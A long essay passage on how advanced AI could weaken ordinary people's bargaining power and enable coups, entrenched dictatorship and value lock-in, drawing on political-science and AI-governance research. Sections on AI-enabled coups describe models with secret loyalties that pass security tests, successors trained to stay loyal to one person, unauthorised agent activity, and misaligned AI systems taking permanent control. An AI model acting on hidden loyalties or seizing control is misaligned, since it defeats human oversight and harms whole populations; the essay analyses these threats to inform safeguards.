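*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) explains why rulers have sometimes responded to a threat of revolt by sharing power when they could have offered money. People can usually threaten revolt only now and then, for instance when a lost war has weakened the government. The ruler can promise them lower taxes, but he has no reason to keep his word once the threat has passed. Giving them the vote is a more credible concession because it is harder to take back.

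Suppose a revolt would be worth 4 a year to the people for ever, which comes to 40 at a discount factor of 0.9. The ruler can pay them at most 10 in any year, and he pays only in years when they could revolt. If they can revolt this year, and the chance that they can do so in any later year is q, accepting his money is worth

10 + 90q.

This reaches 40 only if q is at least a third. If the people can threaten the ruler one year in five, his money is worth only 28 to them, so they revolt. If the vote would get them 5 every year, it is worth 50, which is enough to prevent a revolt.

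People who can threaten revolt nearly all the time may never get real power, because the ruler has to keep paying them anyway. Acemoglu and Robinson think this helps explain imperial Germany. Germany had a large, permanently organised socialist movement, and in the 1880s Bismarck's government introduced sickness, accident and old-age insurance without letting parliament control the government.

Now suppose machines defend the ruler, and the value of a revolt falls from 40 to 4. A single payment of 4 is enough to prevent a revolt, so he doesn't need to offer anyone the vote. If a revolt would be hopeless, he doesn't need to pay anything.

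British history partly supports the theory. In 1831, after the House of Lords rejected a bill to extend the vote, rioters burned part of central Bristol, and parliament passed a similar bill the next year. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that areas closer to the farm riots of 1830 and 1831 elected more supporters of reform. But the reform left out most men and all women, and fear of revolution explains later extensions of the vote less well. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argue that part of the elite wanted a wider electorate because that would make politicians spend money on things like clean water instead of favours for a few. If they are right, a ruling group might share power without fearing revolution, as long as it benefits from what the new voters want.

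### What oil states suggest about income without workers

Several governments depend on income from oil, though none yet depends on income from AI. A ruler who gets his money from a few oilfields can keep taxes low, buy loyalty and pay for a large police force. He also gains less from an educated workforce. Political scientists call countries that depend on this kind of income rentier states.

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Those that depended more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for differences such as income. He found some evidence that low taxes and generous spending reduced the demand for democracy, that oil money paid for repression, and that oil wealth did not move people into the kinds of jobs where workers usually organise.

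In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), however, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found no general tendency for a country to become less democratic as its oil income grew, and some of their tests suggested a slight tendency towards more democracy. They pointed out that oil-dependent countries may have been undemocratic for other reasons, so they followed individual countries over time, in some cases starting long before the country found oil.

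Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the effect depends on the period. Foreign companies kept much of the profit until governments took over their oil industries in the 1970s. Using Haber and Menaldo's data, Andersen and Ross found that oil did hinder democracy after about 1980. This timing makes sense if the harm comes from income that a ruler doesn't have to collect from his people. A state that taxed a few AI companies would have that kind of income.

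Norway is the exception people usually cite. It was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service when it struck oil in 1969, and it now saves its oil revenue in a fund and spends only a small part of the fund each year. But Norwegians still do most of the country's work, pay high taxes and staff the army, so their government has always needed them. Norway is good evidence that strong institutions can survive a windfall, but we can infer little from it about whether they would survive if nobody needed the citizens' work. Strong institutions can also fail under less pressure. Venezuela had been a democracy for 40 years when Hugo Chávez took office in 1999, and oil money helped him weaken its courts and elections.

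The Gulf monarchies show that doing the work is not enough to win rights. In Qatar nearly nine residents in ten are foreigners, and they do most of the work. The ruling family shares the country's wealth with its citizens because it wants their loyalty. The foreign workers have no vote, and for decades most could not change jobs without their employer's permission. An employer could send home a worker who complained and easily hire another. AI could put most people in an even weaker position, because they could be replaced by copies of an AI system, which need no flight or training.

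The example of oil states may understate AI's effect, because their rulers still need human soldiers and officials. It may also overstate the effect, because most of these states were poor and undemocratic when they found oil, while many of the leading AI companies are in a rich, long-established democracy. The oil evidence supports the modest claim that rulers with independent income find it easier to ignore their people, but it can't show how far a government would go if it didn't need people at all.

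### How people could lose influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) treats oil states as one example of a wider problem. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well mainly because none of them can run without people. If AI takes over the work, people could lose their influence even if no AI system rebels and each one does what its operator asked.

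The argument starts with the economy, where people earn money by working and steer production by what they buy. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of output. AI systems work day and night and aren't covered by the minimum wages and safety rules that protect human staff, so a company that insists on human workers and managers may lose to one that doesn't. Firms and students also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to acquire soon, which makes the change come sooner. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise and then collapse before AI can do every job, so the early years could be misleadingly comfortable.

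People might remain rich, living on shares or state payments, but have less and less say over what the economy does. Or AI-run businesses might outbid them for land and energy until people could not afford necessities.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that culture has had a natural limit on harmful ideas, because a belief that ruined the people who held it tended to disappear along with them. AI systems could keep spreading such a belief however many people it harmed. Their early example is Sydney, an unstable personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the text ended up in the training data of later models, and models from other companies could then adopt the same personality with little prompting. Sydney did little damage, so it is weak evidence that AI could sustain a ruinous belief. The argument still matters for totalitarian rule,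 because an official ideology has always needed a fair number of believers to enforce it, and AI officials could enforce one that no human believed.

The state stops needing people in three ways. AI companies replace workers as the source of tax revenue, machines replace soldiers and police who might refuse an order, and AI systems draft and interpret laws that citizens may no longer be able to understand. Elections could continue, but officials would have less reason to care about the results.

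Kulveit and colleagues warn that using the state to protect people from the economy, for example by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, makes people depend even more on the state. Workers can threaten to stop paying tax, but people who live on state payments can't, and the state can threaten to cut off their income.

This argument relies heavily on competition to explain why companies and governments would hand over decisions even if their leaders would prefer to keep people in charge. Rival companies and armies do face that pressure, but a singleton, a single power with no rivals, would not. It could keep people in jobs and offices that machines would fill better, though it might not want to. The argument also requires AI to keep improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption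 they share. If progress stalled while a tenth of essential jobs still needed people, those who could do them might be able to stop the whole economy, which would give them enormous bargaining power.

### Growth without a reason to be generous

In their 2025 essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that governments and companies invest in ordinary people largely because they profit from those people's work, and will stop investing once AI does that work better. They call this the "intelligence curse" after the "resource curse", the idea that oil or mineral wealth can leave a country's people worse off. They expect companies to automate from the bottom of the hierarchy upwards, first by hiring fewer beginners and later by replacing managers.

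Growth could continue while the curse takes hold. Suppose a government taxes all output at 50 per cent, and AI raises output tenfold while replacing most human work.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Output from people's work | 100 | 20 |
| Output from AI | 0 | 980 |
| Tax revenue | 50 | 500 |
| Revenue lost if half the workers strike | 25 | 5 |
| Loss as a share of revenue | 50% | 1% |

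Before AI, a strike by half the workers costs the government half its revenue, so it will probably negotiate. After AI, the same strike costs it 1 per cent, and it may not bother. Schools and clinics also stop paying for themselves. If better schools raise what people produce by a fifth, they bring in 10 in extra tax before AI but only 2 afterwards, so a government that cares only about revenue would no longer spend 5 on them.

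The same government could easily afford to double what it used to spend on its people, but whether it did would now depend on what the rulers wanted. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, which studies how the world might handle advanced AI, told 80,000 Hours that rich countries already let people in poor countries starve, although preventing it would cost them little. She considers mass starvation a serious worry if a few companies or countries end up with the power.

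Equatorial Guinea comes closest to a real example of the table. After companies found large oil reserves there in the 1990s, its income per person briefly rose to the level of some European countries. Teodoro Obiang, who had ruled since 1979, stayed in power. His family became very rich, while most people remained poor.

These cases undermine the third step of the hopeful argument. If a society can keep growing without most of its members, growth gives nobody a reason to look after them. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that advanced AI is more dangerous in an economy that aims at endless growth, because AI developers would in effect train it to pursue growth at people's expense. They propose aiming instead for everyone to have enough within environmental limits. But a society whose economy had stopped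 growing could also neglect the members it didn't need.

### How few people could seize power

A small group might seize power before people gradually lose their influence. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe three ways AI that surpasses the best human experts would make it easier to seize a state, including an established democracy.

A head of state or general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. Suppose a plot needs ten battalion commanders, and each has a 90 per cent chance of going along with it. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten go along is only about 35 per cent (0.9¹⁰). If copies of one AI model command the battalions, they will probably all decide the same way, so the plot's chances are about 90 per cent, or higher if the plotter chose how to train the model. But this uniformity could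 also defeat him, because a model reliably trained to refuse illegal orders would refuse in every battalion at once.

AI systems could also have secret loyalties. Without any other human knowing, the head of an AI company could tell the AI systems working there to make the next generation of models loyal to him, and that generation could make its successors loyal to him too. If the company then sold models to the army, those models might pass every security test and still obey him when he chose to act.

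Finally, a few people might have sole use of the most capable AI systems. They could get better advice than anyone else on strategy, propaganda, cyberattacks and gaps in the constitution. According to a summary of the coups report, plotters have often needed only a few battalions, provided they could stop other forces from intervening. Someone with exclusive access to these systems might therefore be able to stage a successful coup even if only a small part of the army consisted of machines.

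AI would make resistance less effective after a coup. The strike that defeated Kapp worked because nobody else could run Berlin's power stations, and the officials who ignored him were hard to replace. An AI workforce could run the power stations and do the officials' work. Davidson and colleagues point out that the new ruler could later replace even his own supporters with AI.

Hadshar thinks power could also become extremely concentrated without a coup. In one of her scenarios, the United States still holds elections, but political parties use AI systems from big technology companies to choose candidates, and the systems favour candidates who suit the companies. Nobody has a job, so voters back whoever offers the largest state payments. A handful of very rich people decide foreign policy and investment, and most voters are content because they are getting richer. Money would matter more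 than it does now because it could buy unlimited loyal labour. Today, a billionaire has to find skilled people willing to do what he wants, and large organisations are hard to manage.

In a November post for Forethought's newsletter, nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, compares the ways in which fewer than 25 people might come to control humanity's future. The post assumes that someone builds superintelligent AI this century and that such systems reliably do what their controllers intend. The two likeliest routes are that an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, and that the elected head of a democracy joins forces with a leading AI company. Company leaders acting alone are less likely to succeed, because their own government can see them becoming too powerful and has the means to stop them. (For the probabilities, see *What has ended oppressive regimes, and what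 AI would remove*.)

This ranking depends on the government noticing in time. It also means that the government, which is best placed to stop a company, is the institution most likely to be part of the problem, since most of the risk that nonplus estimates involves a head of government.

### What people might still have to bargain with

Assadi imagines that people who can't sell their work might still live on what they own. If shares rise a hundredfold, a family with $10,000 in a pension fund has $1 million, but a family with no savings gets nothing. Hadshar stresses that property is also easier to seize than labour. A government can transfer a worker's shares to somebody else by changing the law, but even if it imprisons her, it can't take her ability to work and use it without her.

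The vote may be worth more. Retired people in rich democracies do little paid work, yet governments pay them pensions and treat their illnesses at great expense. They vote in large numbers, and younger voters have parents and expect to grow old themselves. If everyone stopped working, all voters would be in a similar position to pensioners and could agree to tax the AI companies. But pensioners live in states that still depend on the majority who work, and no country has tested whether votes can still constrain a government that doesn't need its voters as soldiers, civil servants or taxpayers. In Qureshi's summary of the interview, Hadshar doubts that checks and balances developed over centuries at human speed will automatically work against much faster AI workforces.

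Rivalry among AI owners could help too. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no company now earns as much as 1 per cent of the world's income and no country earns more than a quarter. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, says the leading AI companies have been within a few months of one another in capability. She considers this balance precarious, especially if AI speeds up its own improvement. A three-month lead means little when progress takes years, but it could be decisive if a company's systems made several years' worth of progress in that time. Cotra also worries that rival countries' military AI systems might cooperate against their own governments.

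The economist Kaushik Basu, in *Is an AI-pocalypse inevitable?*, notes that the only country to use atomic bombs in war did so when no other country had them. Restraint came after the Soviet Union and others built their own. This is a fair argument that rivals deter one another, but the nuclear balance did little for people under either side's power. In 1956 Soviet tanks crushed an uprising in Hungary, and the United States did not intervene, partly because it feared a nuclear war.

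AI could strengthen ordinary people as well. A tenant could have legal advice as good as her landlord's, and a local newspaper could check every contract the city signs. Hadshar says she would not worry about concentrated power if AI increased everyone's capabilities equally. But she expects rich people and large organisations to gain far more, because they can run many more copies of better systems. Ordinary people could partly make up for this by their numbers. If 100 million citizens each spent $20 a month on AI, they would spend $24 billion a year, enough for a lot of investigation and legal work. But they would have to coordinate, and most would rent their AI from a few suppliers. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. A government that controlled those companies could cut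 off its critics' access to AI while keeping its own.

Davidson and colleagues propose measures that would preserve some of the old limits on power. Developers would audit their models for secret loyalties and share the most capable systems with several institutions. Governments would set rules for their own use of AI and buy systems for critical work from several independent suppliers, so that no one person could corrupt them all. Military AI that refused illegal orders could be a more dependable check than human soldiers, who may obey out of fear for themselves or their families. But a ruler who controls the courts or the AI's training could change what it treats as illegal. Citizens have the best chance of winning these safeguards while soldiers and officials are still human and can refuse to work for a government that won't adopt them.

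## What has ended oppressive regimes, and what AI would remove

Dictators have lost power more often to their own soldiers and officials than to popular uprisings. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed about two-thirds of them.

| How the leader fell | Leaders | Share |
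|---|---|---|
| Coup by insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

A regime often survives the fall of its leader. When autocratic regimes do fall, another autocracy replaces them about half the time, according to *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014), in which Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz traced 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. Military regimes lasted roughly 7 years on average, personal dictatorships about 11, and regimes run by a dominant party about 26. Geddes explains the difference by what insiders lose when a regime ends. Officers can return to their barracks and keep their careers, so a divided junta may give up power fairly easily. Party officials would all lose their positions together, so they have a reason to settle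 their quarrels.

Most of these regimes were authoritarian. There have been too few totalitarian regimes for averages to mean much, so each one's history has to be studied separately.

### Three endings and a survivor

Nazi Germany lasted 12 years before foreign armies destroyed it. In July 1944 a group of German officers set off a bomb at Hitler's headquarters, but he survived and the regime executed thousands of people in revenge. Most of the army fought on until Soviet troops were in Berlin.

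The Soviet Union lasted 74 years, but its most murderous period ended with Stalin's death in March 1953. Within weeks his successors announced an amnesty that freed more than a million prisoners. Three years later Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin to a closed session of the party congress. The state remained a dictatorship until Mikhail Gorbachev, who took office in 1985, relaxed censorship and allowed contested elections. In August 1991 hardliners tried to reverse his reforms, but an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed in three days. The Soviet Union dissolved that December.

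Totalitarian rule in China ended after Mao Zedong died in September 1976. Less than a month later, his successor, Hua Guofeng, arrested the four leaders of the most radical faction, including Mao's widow. The party then gave up much of its control over daily life but kept its control over politics, so the regime survived.

North Korea's regime has lasted since 1948. It survived a famine in the 1990s that killed hundreds of thousands of people, and the deaths of two leaders. Kim Il Sung spent years preparing his son to succeed him. His grandson, Kim Jong Un, had an uncle executed in 2013. The state restricts foreign news, sorts families by their supposed loyalty, and deters invasion with nuclear weapons and an alliance with China. It managed most of this with paper files and human informers, so a totalitarian regime can last three generations without AI.

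In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan concluded from such cases that totalitarian regimes were fairly safe from their own subjects. He thought they changed mainly because a founder died and less fanatical successors took over, and because free countries defeated them or exposed their failures. A regime that solved succession and had no free neighbours might therefore last indefinitely. Caplan was writing before modern AI and worried more about genetic screening for obedience and about world government. AI could affect both weaknesses he identified, as well as the splits and revolts that have ended less extreme dictatorships.

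### Foreign enemies

No past empire came close to ruling the world. According to 80,000 Hours, the Mongols controlled about a fifth of the world's land and the British Empire about a quarter. A state with much better AI than its rivals might take over more of the world, by conquest or by threats alone, and could then watch everyone else for signs of a competing AI programme.

*ForeWord*, the newsletter of the research group Forethought, describes one way this could happen. A country with a large lead in rocketry could put interceptors in orbit and destroy its rivals' rockets as they took off. It would then have the resources of the solar system to itself, and its economy might eventually outgrow the rest of the world's. A first attempt at the interceptor system might cost $150 billion to $390 billion. Rivals could respond by launching many rockets at once, shooting down the interceptors or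 threatening war on Earth. Forethought gives about a 5 per cent chance that an early lead in space would be decisive, and about an 85 per cent chance that it would be large but that rivals could still catch up. The United States is best placed to build such a system, so a decisive lead might well go to a democracy. Whether it stayed a democracy would depend on the limits on its government (see *Why rulers have needed their people, and how AI changes that*).

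A regime can also be safe from invasion without ruling the world. 80,000 Hours considers the case of a totalitarian government entrenching itself in one large country. The government would not have to develop the technology first, because it could buy, copy or steal it. If it also had nuclear weapons, it might be as hard to invade as North Korea and far better at controlling its people. But it would still face pressure from neighbouring countries, which a world dictatorship would not have.

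### The ruler's death

Some rulers have tried to avoid death. 80,000 Hours, drawing on the philosopher William MacAskill, mentions Chinese emperors who took elixirs of immortality, some probably poisonous, and Kim Il Sung, who received blood transfusions from young Koreans. Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan spent millions on life-extension research that reportedly produced only a yogurt drink.

A ruler's death seldom brings down his regime. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Frantz looked at 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014 and found that the regime survived in 92 per cent of cases. A ruler's death has more effect on how the regime governs. After Stalin died, his deputies, who had lived in fear of him, stopped the worst of the terror, partly to protect themselves.

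An AI system could remove this opportunity by pursuing the dead ruler's aims indefinitely. But his deputies would have strong reasons to switch it off as soon as he died. In 1953 Lavrentiy Beria controlled the secret police, and his rivals needed army officers to arrest him. To inherit power, an AI would already have to command the police and the army, so the ruler would have to trust it with them while he was alive. A cautious dictator might hesitate, because the AI could then use them to remove him.

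### Splits at the top

A coup takes several people, and any of them may give it away. If each of ten plotters has a 5 per cent chance of doing so, the ruler hears of the plot about 40 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If AI that monitors officials' calls, movements and spending raises each plotter's chance to 30 per cent, the ruler hears of it about 97 per cent of the time. Officials who know this may never start plotting.

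Dario Amodei argued in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that people are often unwilling to carry out repression beyond a certain point, and that AI would remove this check too. The soldiers who refused to attack the Russian parliament in 1991 are a good example of such unwillingness. He was concerned about swarms of autonomous drones, surveillance of whole populations, propaganda fitted to each person, and AI advice on strategy. He worried most about the Chinese Communist Party using them, but he also listed democratic governments and AI companies. His own company, Anthropic, would gain commercially from the limits on chip sales to China that he recommends, though that does not make the argument wrong.

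Stefan Torges argues in Forethought's newsletter that no single illegal order can cause a catastrophe in present armies, because the officers and soldiers who receive it can, in narrow circumstances, use their own judgment. If AI systems replace them, control may become concentrated at the very top. Nuclear weapons also put overwhelming force in the hands of a few people, so Torges suggests borrowing from their safeguards, such as cryptographic checks that an order is genuine.

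That check would stop a thief but not a lawful commander. In the same newsletter, Tom Davidson imagines a legal order, given through the proper channels, to connect an entirely automated army to one terminal. Obeying would make a coup possible for whoever later sits at the terminal, but refusing would mean disobeying a legitimate government without evidence that it has bad intent. Davidson offers no solution. A rule against following illegal orders would not stop an AI from taking legal steps that make a later coup easy.

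### Revolt and surveillance

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, employed about 91,000 people in 1989, or one for every 180 inhabitants, and had well over 100,000 informers, but they still could not follow everyone's conversations. People speak roughly 16,000 words a day, so 16 million people speak about 256 billion. If a language model could read a million transcribed words for 20 cents, it could do the hardest part of the Stasi's job, reading everything people said, for about $51,000 a day, or $19 million a year. Microphones and transcription would add to the cost.

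However, knowing about discontent was not enough to save the East German government. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. The authorities knew about the march and had forces ready, but they let it pass. They might have acted differently if those forces had been machines. Surveillance and automated force therefore matter most in combination, because a government with both could find its opponents and not doubt that its orders against them would be carried out.

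The study of Chinese facial recognition described earlier is the best evidence that AI already helps governments contain protest. Repression can also start before anybody protests. Police in Xinjiang use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines records from checkpoints, cameras and officials' visits and flags people for investigation. Human Rights Watch examined the platform's app in 2019 and found that the grounds for suspicion included using too much electricity and avoiding neighbours.

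Such systems make many mistakes, even when they are accurate by ordinary standards. Suppose 1,000 people in a country of 16 million are plotting against the government, and a system classifies 99 per cent of people correctly. It flags 990 of the plotters and about 160,000 innocent people. Fewer than one flagged person in 100 is guilty, so a democratic court could not convict anyone on a flag alone, but a totalitarian police force might detain everyone flagged. In the past it would have needed guards and prisons for about 161,000 people, and their relatives would have had a new grievance. Automation would reduce both the cost of guarding the detainees and the danger from their relatives.

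Democracies use similar tools. In June 2026 Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared the Xinjiang platform with five other systems: licence-plate readers in the United States, police facial-recognition vans in Britain, the Dutch system SlimmeCheck, Israel's Lavender and Russia's Sfera. They followed each through ten stages, from the original idea to its current use. They had expected the features that enable authoritarian practices to differ greatly between regimes. Instead they found the same ones in democracies and autocracies, in different combinations:

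- authorities gathered administrative data in one place and used it for policing or political punishment;
- regulation failed to deter misuse;
- the people who were supposed to check the system's output did not do so properly;
- the system recorded traits such as ethnicity that identified vulnerable groups.

Sania and colleagues also found that dividing a system among many agencies and companies is not a reliable protection. Security bodies that run a centralised system often escape formal oversight, but when many parties share a system, each can say that another is responsible. The study covered only six systems, chosen partly because enough public information about them existed in English, so it cannot show how common these problems are. It also treats authoritarianism as a set of practices, so the comparison does not imply that Britain and China are equally repressive. It does suggest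 that a government which turned against its people would already have some of the tools it needed. Britain's courts, newspapers and elections can still restrain how the police use those tools.

Rebels can use AI too, for instance to encrypt messages or expose propaganda. This helps most when they can get their own computers and models, which would be very hard for digital minds running on the ruler's hardware.

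### Changing beliefs

A regime that survived all these dangers could still lose its purpose as one generation replaced another. Gorbachev rose through the Communist Party, then weakened its rule because he no longer believed it had to govern as it did. To prevent this, a regime would need a way to keep its aims the same for a very long time.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) describes how a regime might preserve its founder's aims. The paper assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. The regime would first have to store the aims without loss. A written constitution records only words, and later readers argue over what they mean. With AGI, the regime could store a whole mind that understands the founder's intentions and ask it about new cases.

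Digital copies decay, but a regime can compare them and repair the damage. Suppose a rule has a 1 per cent chance each year of becoming corrupted in any one copy. With a single copy, the chance that the rule survives 1,000 years intact is about 1 in 23,000. With nine copies in different places, a computer can compare them every year and correct any that disagree with the majority. The rule is now lost only if at least five copies go wrong in the same year. If the copies fail independently, the chance of that is

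126 × 0.01⁵ × 0.99⁴, plus some much smaller terms,

or about 1 in 82 million. Over a million years the chance of losing the rule is about 1.2 per cent. With 15 copies it falls below one in a million.

Aims are easier to store than to follow faithfully, because an AI system has to learn as the world changes, and what it learns might alter its goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several precautions. The regime could often reset systems to a state it had tested. For an important decision, it could start a fresh copy of the original mind, give it only the information it needs, and ask for its judgment. It could also brief several copies differently, have them debate, and take a majority vote.

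Voting removes random errors, but not errors that all the copies share. If the same new argument against the regime would convince every copy that heard it, the vote would be unanimous and the regime would change. The regime's only sure protection is to keep the copies from hearing the argument. Finnveden and colleagues accept that a very conservative regime might do this, and might stop philosophy or even technological progress. They also allow that minds free to reflect might converge on similar values wherever they start. In that case, a regime could preserve whatever aims it liked only by restricting thought, which an oppressive regime would presumably be willing to do.

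The last requirement is power. Finnveden and colleagues think that a regime with uncontested military and economic dominance could probably keep it for millions of years. It could store copies of itself across the Earth and later on other planets, and loyal AI systems would far outnumber everyone else. It might not need to control every detail of life. Stopping others from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival power or leaving for unclaimed parts of space might be enough. The obvious exception is an encounter with a stronger civilisation from elsewhere. (See *Whether competition between civilisations would remove oppression*.)

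Finnveden and colleagues say explicitly that they are arguing only that all of this is feasible, not that it is likely. The same methods could preserve a ban on terrible weapons, or a requirement to make decisions democratically. They also suspect that values might stabilise without anyone planning it, if people stopped dying, technology stopped changing and AI could serve any set of values equally well. An oppressive order could then last because nothing disrupted it.

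### How such a regime might still fail

A dictator controls human officials partly through fear, because they have careers, families and bodies, and they know what happened to their predecessors. He can threaten to delete an AI agent, but that affects its behaviour only if it cares about surviving. Otherwise he has to rely on its training, which does not yet give reliable control. According to Forethought, OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents since the attack on Hugging Face. A dictator might find AI agents harder to control than OpenAI did, because engineers who fear him may hide evidence that a system is disloyal, as Larionov hid the state of Ryazan's herds.

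Unreliable AI would endanger a dictator and make his rule less stable, but it would not necessarily protect his subjects from oppression. Finnveden and colleagues expect that if people keep building more capable AI without learning to control it, AI systems with the wrong aims will probably end up ruling permanently. Those systems might use the dictator's cameras and drones for their own purposes.

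Rivalry among the people in charge is harder to remove. In Svolik's table, 241 of the 303 leaders fell to something other than an uprising or public pressure. AI that prevented both would have kept more than the other 62 in power, because insiders often move against a ruler during mass protests. But five people who jointly control an automated army have good reason to fear one another. Concentrating command this way protects the regime from its people but puts the ruler at greater risk from his colleagues, since a coup might need only a stolen password or a hidden instruction in the software.

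The public gains more from a palace coup when the rivals need supporters. Stalin's heirs competed partly by offering relief from terror, and Boris Yeltsin defeated the hardliners in 1991 with the help of crowds and sympathetic soldiers. Rivals fighting over access to a data centre would have less reason to offer the public anything, so rulers could replace one another for centuries without changing how they treat their subjects.

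The aims themselves may also contain mistakes. A dictator might tell his system to protect the nation from its enemies for ever. In 10,000 years the system would have to decide whether the nation includes people with edited genes or digital copies of its citizens, and he would have left no instructions. It could consult a stored copy of him, but that copy would know little about the world it was judging. Error correction would not fix a badly written rule, because it only keeps the rule from changing. Some mistakes would eventually destroy the regime. For example, a system that froze technology too early might still be on Earth when the ageing Sun made the planet uninhabitable, though that is at least hundreds of millions of years away.

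The dictator could guard against mistakes by keeping a way to change the system's aims, but his successors, a thief or a reformer might then use it. If he destroys it, he can't correct errors he notices later. Finnveden and colleagues think it possible that almost nobody would choose to create an institution they could not change afterwards. This is somewhat reassuring about the most extreme kind of lock-in, but less so about a ruler who keeps the power to change the system for himself and expects medicine or a digital copy to keep him alive.

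### What the probability estimates measure

Several people have estimated how likely such outcomes are. Their figures range from 1 in 30,000 to nearly 1 in 4, but they refer to different events.

| Estimate by | Event | Conditions | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan | A totalitarian world government arises within 1,000 years and lasts at least 1,000 more | None | 5% |
| 80,000 Hours, earlier version | A totalitarian regime gains a decisive lead through AI and keeps power in perpetuity | None | 0.003% (1 in 30,000) |
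| 80,000 Hours, current version | Someone uses new technology, particularly AI, to entrench their rule, over roughly the next century | None | 0.3% (1 in 330) |
| nonplus | Fewer than 25 people control humanity's future | Superintelligent AI this century, which reliably obeys its controllers | 23% |

As 80,000 Hours quotes him, Caplan lowers his probability of lasting totalitarianism from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not decrease over the next 1,000 years, and raises it to 25 per cent if the number falls to one. He therefore thinks lasting totalitarianism is 250 times as likely under a single world state as under continued division. The figures also imply that he puts the chance of a single world state at no more than 20 per cent, because a higher chance would put his overall estimate above 5 per cent.

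80,000 Hours estimated the risk of a permanently entrenched regime by multiplying three guesses. The earlier version used a 10 per cent chance that AI gives whoever controls it a decisive advantage, a 3 per cent chance that the first state to have it is or becomes totalitarian, and a 1 per cent chance that this state can entrench itself for ever. The current version uses a 25 per cent chance that entrenchment becomes technically possible, a 25 per cent chance that someone attempts it, and a 5 per cent chance that the attempt succeeds. The revision followed feedback from readers and raised the estimate about a hundredfold, partly because a broader definition now includes attempts by a democracy's leader or a private group.

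In *David Althaus's Shortform*, Althaus gave a considerably higher probability than 80,000 Hours' estimate of 1 in 30,000, though he had not thought about it much. He was also estimating a broader outcome, in which a totalitarian regime controls a non-trivial part of humanity's future. A regime that permanently held one large country might count. He suggested that they might disagree about whether other countries have strong reasons to stop a totalitarian superpower, as 80,000 Hours argues. 80,000 Hours says its estimate is low partly because it expects people to make a great effort to prevent the outcome, so using the estimate to justify not trying would undermine one of its assumptions.

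The 23 per cent in nonplus's post may be compatible with 80,000 Hours' much lower current figure, because rule by fewer than 25 people need not be totalitarian or last for millennia. It might be a generous oligarchy or break up within a generation. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the post's conditions hold, a 20 per cent chance that the small group then rules in a totalitarian way, and a 15 per cent chance that its rule lasts for thousands of years. The probability of lasting totalitarian rule by this route is then 0.23 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.15, or about 0.35 per cent, close to 80,000 Hours' figure.

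But these three extra numbers are invented, and 80, 50 and 50 per cent would be just as easy to defend and would give about 4.6 per cent, close to Caplan's figure. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to estimates of this kind for human extinction, and their objection applies here too. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire because many houses have burned, and an astronomer can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact because the physics is well understood. For an unprecedented event caused by future AI, there is neither a suitable set of past cases nor a tested theory, so an estimate is only personal judgment expressed as a number. A forecaster's record on ordinary questions cannot show whether she is good at judging very rare events either, since someone who says 1 per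 cent and someone who says 0.01 per cent will nearly always look equally right.

This is a good reason not to base a policy on the difference between 0.3 and 5 per cent. It is a weaker objection to comparisons such as Caplan's between one country and many. Nobody can confirm that the ratio is 250, but historians can examine the cases behind the claim that independent countries make lasting tyranny less likely, including the defeat of Nazi Germany by foreign armies in 1945.

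## Whether competition between civilisations would remove oppression

The countries that defeated Nazi Germany produced much more in total than Germany and its allies. Something similar might happen between civilisations. If oppressive civilisations waste their people's talents, they should grow more slowly than free ones, and even a small difference in growth rate leads to an enormous difference in size if it lasts long enough.

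If two civilisations start at the same size, and one grows by 10 per cent a year and the other by 9 per cent, the first will be about 2.5 times as large after a century (1.10¹⁰⁰ / 1.09¹⁰⁰) and about 9,000 times as large after a millennium. It could then probably buy, absorb or conquer the other easily.

Competition would favour whichever civilisation grows faster, which may not be the kinder one. The evidence on democracy and growth does not show that free societies have a permanent advantage, and looking after the weak could be a disadvantage. Suppose two civilisations start at the same size, and each could grow by 10 per cent a year if it invested its entire surplus. If one spends a tenth of its surplus on people who produce nothing, it grows by 9 per cent instead. After a thousand years, the civilisation that abandoned such people would be about 9,000 times as large as the other.

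### How long a lead can last

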